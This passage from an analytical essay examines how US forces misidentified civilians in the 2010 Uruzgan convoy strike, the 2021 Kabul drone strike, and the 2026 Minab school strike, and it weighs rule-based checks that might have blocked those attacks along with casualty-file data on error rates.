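| About 7:30 | The vehicles stop for repairs, and no rifles are visible. | The men have left their weapons inside. |
| 8:46 | The vehicles are in open country, at least 15 km from Khod. | A Taliban force is completing an encirclement, so helicopters attack. |

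Most of these observations fitted civilians as well as fighters. Travellers in Taliban country have good reason to post lookouts, and devout Muslims on any side pray at dawn. The Predator pilot told investigators that the people had moved "tactically" rather than randomly, as he would expect of normal civilians. The screeners described the same early scene as men standing and sitting. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* points out that the pilot never specified what normal movement would have looked like.

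In more than three and a half hours, the watchers positively identified only three weapons, and these may have been the same one seen repeatedly. The pilot first spoke of about 200 sightings of long objects, then of about 30 weapons, and finally conceded that the screeners had definitely identified only one or two. Because rifles were common in the area, finding so few among more than 20 men was weak evidence of a Taliban attack force.

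Much of the suspicion came from intercepted radio messages. The Taliban were calling for fighters, and the calls seemed to match what the vehicles did. At one point, passengers got back into the vehicles just as a commander was telling his men to head for Khod. But the team could not establish that any of the messages came from the vehicles or were meant for the people in them.

Coincidences like this are easy to find when there are many calls and many movements. If calls to move came at random, on average once every ten minutes, about 63 per cent of the vehicles' starts, stops and turns would fall within five minutes of a call by chance. To learn anything from the matches, someone would have had to count the calls that were not followed by a movement, as well as the movements that had no call to account for them.

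### How two children became one adolescent

At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near an SUV, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to identify children than rifles, and told the controller that there were two "possible" children. The investigators' readings of the screeners' messages contain no such qualification, but may not be word for word.

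At 5:40 the screeners saw a man help a child into the back of the SUV. A minute later, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without first consulting the screeners. He and the sensor operator thought they had seen a scuffle in the pickup.

The children's ages came up again during the repair stop at about 7:30, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. By then the screeners had counted 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The sensor operator thought they looked about 12, so the pilot answered "early teens". The screeners agreed and then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

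It is unclear from the published exchanges what had happened to the second child, and no one seems to have asked whether the video could support the conclusion that no women were present. For most of the journey, the camera showed only the pickup in front and part of the second vehicle. The pickup carried only men, and the crew could see into its open back. The women and children were in the two SUVs, where the crew could see passengers only when they got out. Hours of video from this angle could make the crew more confident about the group without showing them anything new about the people in the SUVs.

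Other reports also became more alarming as people passed them on. The commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, but the helicopter crews were told that troops were already in contact with the enemy. They took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons were closing in, although the Predator crew had looked for heavy weapons and found none.

### Driving away from the supposed target

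The vehicles were six or seven kilometres from the nearest troops when the passengers stopped to pray. At about 6:50 two F-15 jets flew over, though the commander had asked for helicopters. Soon afterwards the vehicles turned west, and by 7:19 they were about 11 km from the troops. Shortly after 8:00 a sergeant in Kandahar measured the distance as 12.8 km. One investigator put the distance at the time of the attack at 15 km, and Holder put it at 21 km.

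The team had seen the drive towards Khod as a threat. Once the vehicles turned away, the controller thought they might be avoiding a fight or going round to attack from another side, and the second explanation prevailed. When investigators later asked him whether the people in the convoy could have prevented the attack, he said they could have travelled north.

At 7:10 the screeners told the Predator crew that they thought the vehicles were leaving the area, and added that the vehicles were too far from friendly troops to be outflanking them. The pilot never passed this assessment to the controller. He later defended the flanking theory as the "most conservative" interpretation because it kept the soldiers on the ground safe from a possible attack. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, thought the conservative choice was not to fire, because that avoided killing people who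 posed no threat. With the vehicles so far away, the team could have waited without much added danger to the troops.

Captain Brad Cowan, the military lawyer at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar, advised against a strike. He saw no sign of a hostile act or intent in the video, the vehicles were moving away, and he thought children were probably present. The officers there agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and question the people inside.

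Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the special operations task force at Bagram, had already telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. He had not waited for a briefing or looked at a map. He told investigators that the vehicles showed a suspicious "pattern of life" and were getting closer to Khod, although an icon in the corner of the video showed them heading south-west. Benton was using "pattern of life" for a judgement that hours of surveillance could have corrected.

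The commander in Khod did not know about the plan to stop the vehicles. He had received reports of a second Taliban group coming from the south, and he feared encirclement. He said he told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to attack. The duty officer there said he would have stopped the attack if he had known. The investigators couldn't determine which account was right, because the log they had of the commander's reports ended at 6:50.

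At 8:46 two helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles. The crews stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present. The survivors surrendered. Observers reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. The military put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while the Afghan cabinet said 27 had died, including four women and a child, according to Stars and Stripes.

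### McHale's findings and the Air Force's response

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* quotes the report by Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation. McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and said the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. He said the commander had been patient but others had wasted the time this gave them.

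McHale also criticised the command posts. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the posts failed to give the commander evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. After the strike, they took about 12 hours to report the civilian casualties. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew, because McHale could not recommend discipline for people outside the Army.

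The US Air Force (2010) quoted its chief of staff acknowledging that "mistakes were made", and noted that its drone had not fired. A later Air Force assessment emphasised how closely the intercepted messages had seemed to match the movements on the ground, and called the commander's belief in this match the strongest element in his decision. This explains why he found the threat convincing, but the match was weak evidence because nobody had traced the messages to the vehicles.

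The crew's commanding officer had already disputed that his people were determined to attack. One investigator had found 19 passages in the transcript that suggested the crew leaned towards a strike, and 13 in which they changed the screeners' assessments. The commanding officer replied that the crew's remarks to one another had not affected what the pilot told the controller, and that the controller had wanted a strike from the start. The records support his second point, since at 5:12, three minutes after the crew first saw one of the vehicles, the controller said they needed to destroy them all. But the word "possible" and the missing message about distance show that the crew's views did affect what the controller heard. Gregory similarly concludes in Geographical Imaginations that others had already cast the vehicles as a threat and that the crew then strengthened that impression.

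Holder puts more weight on the rules than on the crew. McHale had found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. In Holder's view, the people involved treated the rules as conditions for a strike they already wanted, and looked for facts that would meet each one. An automatic check could have the same weakness, since the same people could supply the same answers to a program. Holder goes too far in claiming that nobody considered whether the passengers might not be insurgents. Cowan did, and the screeners questioned the supposed attack, but their objections did not reach the man who made the decision.

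### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces, who were evacuating people from the airport, received intelligence that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla in another attack. On the morning of 29 August, drone crews found a white Corolla at an address that analysts associated with the group. They followed it for about eight hours with up to six drones.

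The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The table combines the military's account of what its teams believed with what investigators and The New York Times later found.

| Time | What the sensors showed | What the team concluded | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | A white Corolla stops at a suspect address, and a bag changes hands. | This is the ISIS-K car, and the bag may contain explosives. | An aid worker was collecting a computer bag. |
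| During the day | The car makes several stops around the city. | The driver is trying to evade surveillance. | Ahmadi was running errands and giving colleagues lifts. |
| Afternoon | Men carefully load the car. | They are loading explosives. | They were loading containers of water for Ahmadi's home. |
| About 4:50 p.m. | The car enters a courtyard, where one man greets it. | No civilians are at risk. | Ahmadi had come home to a family with many children. |
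| After the strike | There seems to be a second explosion. | The car contained explosives. | A gas cylinder was the probable cause. |

The New York Times and The Washington Post, both quoted by Common Dreams (2021), reported that the drone operator quickly scanned the courtyard, saw one adult man and judged with "reasonable certainty" that the strike would kill no civilians. The missile took about 30 seconds to arrive, and an unnamed military official said three children approached the car during that time. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

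Three days later, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted it had been a mistake.

In November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported the findings of a further review. He found no violation of the law and blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in carrying out the strike. He also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though an observer who wasn't looking for a child could easily have missed it. Said recommended that future teams include someone whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. The Pentagon later decided not to discipline anyone.

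Said thought the warning had probably been sound, but that analysts had connected it to the wrong house. The drone crews never found the Corolla they were meant to follow. The next morning, ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport from a similar car.

White Corollas were very common in Kabul, so the match in make and colour was weak evidence. If ten innocent white Corollas stopped near the suspect address on an ordinary morning, and the wanted one was certain to stop there too, a crew that picked one of the eleven at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of following the right car.

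Central Command had also investigated the strike within weeks. The New York Times sued for the file and in January 2023 reported on 66 partly redacted pages. They showed that analysts had inferred that a package contained explosives because of its size and how carefully men handled it, and had taken the car's "erratic route" as a sign that the driver was avoiding surveillance. Analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within about three hours they had concluded that at least three children were dead. Milley defended the strike days after the military's own analysts had reached that conclusion.

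### Too little time, or too firm a first guess?

McKenzie said that the team in Kabul had not had time to develop a pattern of life. He described the strike as self-defence under extreme time pressure and contrasted it with planned attacks, in which crews can study a target for longer. Critics replied that the team had watched Ahmadi for eight hours and had interpreted everything he did to fit its first guess.

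McKenzie was right that eight hours is short for this kind of analysis. A single day of surveillance could not show that Ahmadi often went to the same office, carried a computer or drove his colleagues. Watching his house for several evenings might have shown children coming out to meet the car. The threat was also real, and if the car had contained a bomb, waiting could have led to another massacre at the airport.

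But his argument also undermines the inference about the route. Without a record of Ahmadi's normal day, analysts had no baseline for calling his driving erratic. They could say only that the car had made many stops, which is ordinary for someone at work. The Predator pilot in Uruzgan also lacked a baseline, and compared the passengers with his own idea of normal civilians.

More time would not necessarily have helped, either, because a team can become more confident from evidence that supports neither conclusion, as the army intelligence analysts did. Suppose a team starts with a 1 in 20 chance that a driver is a bomber. Each day it sees six neutral events and wrongly treats each one as twice as likely if the driver is a bomber. Its estimate rises to about 77 per cent after one day and 99.5 per cent after two.

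A second day would have helped if it had produced evidence that distinguished between the two explanations and the team had taken it seriously. In Kabul, finding out who used Ahmadi's office could have provided that evidence, perhaps within minutes. In Uruzgan, the crew received such evidence more than an hour and a half before the strike, when the screeners reported that the vehicles were leaving the area. So the critics better explain why the teams misread what they saw. McKenzie's point is a stronger argument for treating the conclusions as provisional than for acting on them. These two cases became known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how typical the mistakes were.

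### Which rules would have blocked the attacks

If Arkin's ethical governor had received the teams' labels and the mission rules from his convoy demonstration, it would probably have permitted the attack in Uruzgan, because the vehicles were in open country with no protected building nearby. In Kabul, its decision would have depended on the damage estimate. It might have permitted the strike if the estimate was based on the one man in view, but it could have blocked the strike if the estimate was based on the usual number of people in a family compound.

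The table applies five possible safeguards to the two cases. The first two use only the current state. The others need memory variables.

| The rule blocks an attack if … | Uruzgan | Kabul |
|---|---|---|
| the camera shows a civilian now | Permits, because the passengers look like fighters or are out of sight | Permits, because the operator sees one man and takes him for a legitimate target |
| the target cannot reach the people under threat within 30 minutes | Probably blocks | Permits, because the car is only a few kilometres from the airport |
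| a child has entered the target area and nobody has seen the child leave | Blocks if it receives the screeners' original report | Blocks if someone or something detects the child before launch |
| a headquarters has already chosen to stop and search the target | Blocks if Kandahar's decision reaches the system | Does not apply |
| nobody has confirmed that this is the vehicle in the warning | Does not apply | Blocks, if make and colour do not count as confirmation |

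The travel-time rule could have prevented the Uruzgan strike without any memory of past behaviour. It needs only the positions of the vehicles and the troops, and a realistic speed. The vehicles had seldom exceeded 16 km/h on the rough tracks. At that speed, they would have needed 48 minutes to cover 12.8 km, even in a straight line, and 56 minutes to cover 15 km. The commander thought they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, which would have required an average of 38 to 51 km/h over the 12.8 km. The lieutenant leading the helicopters thought the drive would take at least two hours.

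The program would therefore have to calculate the travel time instead of accepting the commander's estimate. Someone would also have to choose a time limit, since the US definition of "imminent" gave none. A one-hour limit would have allowed the attack if travel time were calculated from the straight-line distance of 12.8 or 15 km. The rule would apply only to attacks in self-defence. If the team had classed a passenger as a wanted Taliban leader, travel time would not have mattered, but the attack would have needed approval from a higher headquarters.

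A memory of the children would have given another reason to hold fire. Let B mean that someone sees a child enter a vehicle and L that someone sees the last child known to be aboard leave for good. The rule for the stored fact C is:

Cₜ = Bₜ ∨ (Cₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬Lₜ)

It has the same form as the earlier rule for a man who surrenders. The screeners' message at 5:40 would have made C true, and C would have stayed true until the attack three hours later, even though no child was in view. A check that used only the latest image would have lost this information as soon as the car door closed.

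The result depends on whose report the program stores. If it had accepted the pilot's wording, its designers would have had to decide whether a "possible" child counts. If the later change to "one adolescent" had cleared C, the program would have permitted the attack. The safer design accepts the screeners' messages directly and clears this warning only when someone sees the child leave. It would sometimes preserve a mistaken sighting, and it is stricter than the law, which does not forbid every attack that endangers a child. In Uruzgan, obeying the program would have had few drawbacks, because the officers in Kandahar already had a plan to stop the vehicles.

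In Kabul, the same rule would have needed a detector able to find the child whom the people watching had missed. If the detector had found the child, C would have kept the sighting through the last two minutes, when the operator saw only one man. Neither kind of check could have detected the three other children before launch, because they approached while the missile was in flight. Someone would have had to predict that they might come out, and the drones had been used that day to follow the car rather than to study the house.

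Memory could also have made the attack on Ahmadi more likely. A program that stored the team's conclusions would have recorded that he had visited a suspect address, collected a bag, evaded surveillance and loaded explosives. He had not evaded surveillance or loaded explosives, and the visit and the bag were innocent. If the check had counted these records as reasons to attack, the case for attacking him would have grown stronger through the day. Stored facts would have been safer here if the check could use them only to block an attack.

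A rule requiring confirmation of the car's identity addresses the error that Said identified. The program would block the attack until someone had identified the car by something that distinguished the ISIS-K Corolla from other white Corollas, such as its number plate or an unbroken track from a place where a reliable source had seen it. A force that knew only the car's make and colour could never satisfy the rule, and would have to stop the car or protect the airport in some other way.

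## The Minab school strike of 2026 and an outdated target record

The teams in Uruzgan and Kabul misread people they were watching. A force can also kill civilians by trusting an old conclusion about a place without rechecking it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The main US target database still listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

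The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times. Satellite images provide firmer evidence about the site.

### How the site changed and the record did not

In 2013 the school's building stood inside the IRGC compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found a wall had appeared between the building and the compound between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, says the walls and entrances were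 complete by 2017. It also describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch, and ground markings for games and for lining up pupils. The school had a website and social media accounts. The IRGC kept its naval base less than 100 yards away.

Some US analysts noticed the changes. In 2019 one of them wrote remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the remarks never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

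That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 Congress's audit office said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Under a Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. One wrong classification can therefore put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list, and comparing the two lists would not reveal the mistake.

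Reports differ on how old the evidence was. The New York Times found that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old (cited in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Both could be right if the image was newer than the assessment attached to it. But an image from about 2019 would probably have shown the walls and the playground, in which case a newer photograph would have helped only if someone had used it to question the label.

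### Warnings and a list of a thousand targets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before the military had its current targeting software. If 1 per cent of target records are wrong, a force attacking 100 targets a day will hit one wrong target on average, and a force attacking 1,000 will hit ten. The error rate may also rise if each target gets less attention.

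The targeting platform showed users alerts about old records. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved some targets despite alerts that the intelligence needed checking again, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". According to a Bulgarian summary of the CNN report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a senior officer had to approve such targets before they went on the strike list. Analysts had reportedly updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until last. This order makes sense for locating targets, because a missile launcher can drive away within the hour, but it risks leaving a building misclassified after it has become a school.

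US doctrine also includes "target vetting", an optional step in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command, which ran the operation, did vet targets before the war, but whether it used this particular procedure remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

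Checking every target would have been a large job, but perhaps a feasible one. If comparing a new image with an old one takes an hour, twenty analysts working ten hours a day could check 1,000 sites in five days. The military may not have had twenty analysts to spare. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that the targeting profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, though he saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

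Another group of specialists might have asked about the school. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams that map where civilians are and propose less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut most of them, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials involved in the investigation said nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, but they could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

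The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage of review. This is compatible with CNN's account of the warnings. A reviewer could know that many records were old and still be confident that this building was military, because nothing in its file contradicted the label.

### The dead

The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., according to the governor of Hormozgan province, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Counts of the dead have varied since the first week. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported an unconfirmed figure from an Iranian diplomat. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a higher one a week later. Two of the latest counts appear in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian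 state outlet Sputnik, relaying Iran's Press TV, and *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE carried by ABC Color.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva, in Stewart and Ali | 150 pupils |
| 11 March | Turse | At least 175 people |
| 24 March | UN and Iranian officials, in Livingstone | At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 |
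| 28 June | Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | About 120 children, nearly 200 people in all |
| July | Iranian state media, in Straight Arrow News | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| July | Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 people, including 120 children |
| 21 September | Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 people, including at least 123 children |
| 22 November | Press TV, in Sputnik | 168 people, including 123 children |
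| 27 November | EFE, in ABC Color | 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker |

EFE's figures add up to 156, the same as Amnesty's total. The claim of 168 dead children probably came from mistaking an early death toll for the number of children killed, since Press TV later gave 168 as the number of people killed. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes the journalist Banafsheh Zand, who doubted the Iranian figures and asked why boys would have been at a girls' school. EFE reported that the school taught both boys and girls, and that 73 of the 120 dead pupils were boys.

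### The unpublished investigation and the UN's findings

Military staff completed the first two stages of a damage assessment within a week and confirmed that US forces were responsible. The Pentagon never authorised the third stage, which would have looked for the causes, according to a CNN report relayed by Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). An Air Force general from outside Central Command began a separate investigation in March. He submitted his report in April, but in October Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report was still unpublished on 27 November.

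By then the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility either, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had linked the impact to a US attack when he testified to the House of Representatives in May. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day. The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, according to the Hindustan Times.

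The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that precautions were so obviously lacking that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The reported warnings support part of this argument, because commanders who overrode them accepted some risk of attacking the wrong places. But commanders could know that the list contained old records without knowing that one entry was a school, and the published accounts do not show that anyone who approved the strike had seen the 2019 note.

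### What is known about Maven's part

Palantir's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that combines more than 150 data sources to help staff choose targets and plan attacks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have acknowledged using Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help select weapons. Cooper has said that humans kept the final decision about what to attack.

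Accounts of Maven's role in this strike rely on unnamed sources. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. They said preparing target lists had once taken hours and now took minutes. They also said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why they expected this.

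Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its denial and the officials' account could both be true, because staff may have counted on a function the company had never promised. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often develop a different understanding of what such tools do.

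Several outlets also asked whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is built into Maven, had picked the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Asser Institute cites New York Times reporting that the school strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude features, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role.

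Sources who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the strike. The wrong label certainly predated the software's use in this campaign. But the software may still have contributed to the error, because a tool that turns an old entry into a recommended target within minutes leaves people less time to question it.

### An old conclusion in place of a new look

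The teams in Uruzgan and Kabul misinterpreted new evidence as it arrived. At Minab, the conclusion may well have been right when an analyst first recorded it, because the building then stood inside a naval compound, but it later became wrong and the record did not change.

Like the stored bit that keeps a surrendered man protected, the database entry stayed in force until someone cancelled it. Such a default is safe only if someone updates the database whenever a building turns civilian. At Minab the building's use changed, but the analyst's remarks about it went into another system.

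The remedy also differs from the one for the men loading a van, because an attacker who can establish a building's present use doesn't need its history. A check that rebuilt the building's description from fresh images, as Arkin's governor does with its evidence, might have protected the school if the software could recognise a playground. That governor would probably have permitted the attack if it had received the database's label instead.

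Pattern-of-life analysis could have helped too. The school's 403 pupils arrived every morning, a pattern that would have been hard to reconcile with a naval facility after a few school days of observation. Even a single clear image might have been enough, since the playground markings stayed visible when the children were indoors.

### Checking the age of the evidence

An age check is easy to program because it needs only today's date and the date of the evidence. If 1 per cent of military sites became civilian each year, the chance that a record had become wrong after n years would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. About 96 of every 1,000 ten-year-old records would be wrong, compared with two or three of every 1,000 that were 90 days old. The Joint Staff's 2015 instruction set 90 days as the age limit for imagery used in estimating civilian harm.

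A check on the age of a target record is safer if it uses the date of the newest evidence that someone used to confirm the target was military, rather than the date of the last review. Analysts opened the file on the Minab building several times after 2019. If each review had reset the record's date, the record would have looked recent even though the classification was just as old.

They also have to decide what happens when a record fails an age check. By CNN's account, the US platform already had something like this check, and commanders overrode it. A warning that appears on a large share of targets is easy to dismiss, especially when one approval can cover many of them. The program could instead block each old target until an analyst has examined new evidence about it.

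A strict block would limit what a force could attack at the start of a war. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US staff set out to update several thousand old target records, and the critical ones took more than a year. A force could update its records in peacetime, or begin with the targets it had already checked. The second option would mean a smaller first attack, which commanders who wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond had reason to resist.

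### Checking records against one another

A consistency check looks for conflicts between sources. Bloomberg's June report suggests automatically comparing target records with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person. For Minab, a program could also have searched the other intelligence systems for notes about the same coordinates and found the remarks from 2019. The school's website would have been another clue.

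The sources have to be independent, since two databases that copied the same old entry would agree. Locations also have to be precise, because the school was less than 100 yards from the base and a misplaced map pin could put it inside the base or make the targeted building look empty. An enemy could also invent a school online to protect a military site. This matters less if a conflict between sources only prompts an analyst to look at a new image, because the false listing then delays the attacker but doesn't determine whether the site is treated as a school.

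After the strike, Palantir reportedly added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. Using software to look for reasons not to attack is sensible, but nobody has published how many records the tools examined, how many of their flags were right or how many errors they missed.

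Those numbers would determine how confident staff could be in a target without a flag. If 10 targets on a list of 1,000 were misclassified, a tool that flagged 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others would flag 8 wrong targets and 99 correct ones. An analyst who spent two hours on each flag would need 214 hours, which a small team could manage. Of the 893 targets without a flag, 2 would still be wrong, or about 0.2 per cent, so staff could reasonably be more confident in them. But if the software had never checked for errors, the error rate among targets without a flag would still be 1 per cent. The officials' account suggests that some staff at Central Command mistakenly took the absence of a flag from such software as a reason for confidence.

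Both kinds of check can miss some changes. If families fleeing the fighting move into an empty barracks overnight, the latest image may be only a day old, and every database may still list the building as military. Only someone watching the place, or a source inside it, could reveal the change before an attack. Even if the record had been correct, a missile aimed at the real naval base could still have hurt the pupils next door. Recent evidence can also be wrong from the start. The footage of Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul would have passed an age check, since it was less than a day old when the missile hit his car.

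## Error across many strikes

The rate at which forces misjudge whom or what they attack is the number of wrong judgements divided by a total, and both numbers are hard to get. Counting wrong judgements requires evidence of who was killed, and it must come from outside the team that ordered the strike. The total could be all strikes, all reports of dead civilians or everyone analysts watched, and each choice gives a different rate.

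### The Pentagon's casualty files

The largest public set of records comes from the air war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. When the military or an outsider reported that a strike might have hurt civilians, the US-led coalition assessed whether the report was "credible", meaning the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. The journalist Azmat Khan sued for these assessments and analysed them for The New York Times. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) draws on 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged the report credible in 216 of the 1,311 assessments.

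The Times also visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, its reporters found the exact place of impact and people who had survived or seen the strike.

*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) sorts the errors behind the credible cases into five kinds. The shares in the table come from Khan's article, except the share for proportionality, which Hathaway and Khan calculated. Proportionality is the legal test of whether expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

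| Kind of error | Share of credible cases in the files | Share of casualties in the files | Share of incidents at visited sites | Share of casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification: the team took civilians for fighters | 4% | not given | 17% | nearly a third |
| The team failed to detect civilians | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three-quarters |
| The strike set off a second explosion | not given | nearly a third | not given | half |
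| A civilian entered the area after the weapon's release | more than half | 10% | not given | not given |
| The judgement on proportionality was doubtful | not given | at least a quarter | not given | not given |

The kinds of error overlap, since a team can miss both a family in a building and the explosives stored there. At the visited sites, the casualty shares for the first three kinds add up to about 150 per cent, so subtracting the other rows from 100 per cent does not give the share caused by misidentification.

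The 4 per cent is a share of the 216 cases in which the military accepted that it had probably hurt civilians, or about nine cases. It does not mean that 4 per cent of strikes hit misidentified people. Dividing 216 by 1,311 doesn't give an error rate for strikes either, because the 1,311 are allegations, and the military could find no matching strike for many of them.

### Why the files contain so few misidentifications

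Misidentification was involved in 17 percent of the cases at the visited sites but 4 percent of those in the files. Lawrence Lewis, who co-wrote *Rethinking the Drone War*, and a colleague had expected military reports to undercount misidentification wherever few American troops were on the ground. Their dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted by Khan, cited research that ranked it among the two leading causes of civilian casualties in US operations.

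If a team has recorded a dead man as a fighter, a reviewer who watches the same video will probably see a fighter too. A child who walks into view after the missile is launched is much easier to recognise as a civilian. Correcting a mistaken label usually takes evidence from the ground, and the coalition collected very little. Across the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for US Central Command, replied that investigators might be unable to reach a site in hostile territory.

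A strike in Mosul on 6 January 2017 shows how an error can go uncounted. Planners had chosen the target building in advance as a headquarters for foreign ISIS fighters. The bombs hit three family homes and killed 16 civilians, but left ISIS buildings down the street untouched. Reviewers watched 82 seconds of video from after the strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report of civilian deaths. The Pentagon did not accept the deaths until September 2020, after years of questions from The Times, so any earlier count of errors based on the cases it deemed credible would have left this strike out.

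The higher figure of 17 per cent is uncertain for a different reason. If it refers to the 35 cases that reporters could examine closely, it represents six incidents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 34 per cent. Strikes whose survivors a reporter can find years later may also differ from the rest. For instance, a strike that killed everyone in a house leaves fewer people to interview.

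### Errors made after long surveillance

The table does not separate out errors caused by pattern-of-life analysis. A team that misreads people's routines can mistake civilians for fighters, which counts as misidentification, or wrongly conclude that a house is empty, which counts as a failure to detect. But teams also made both errors after watching a few seconds of video, and one check for civilians lasted 11 seconds.

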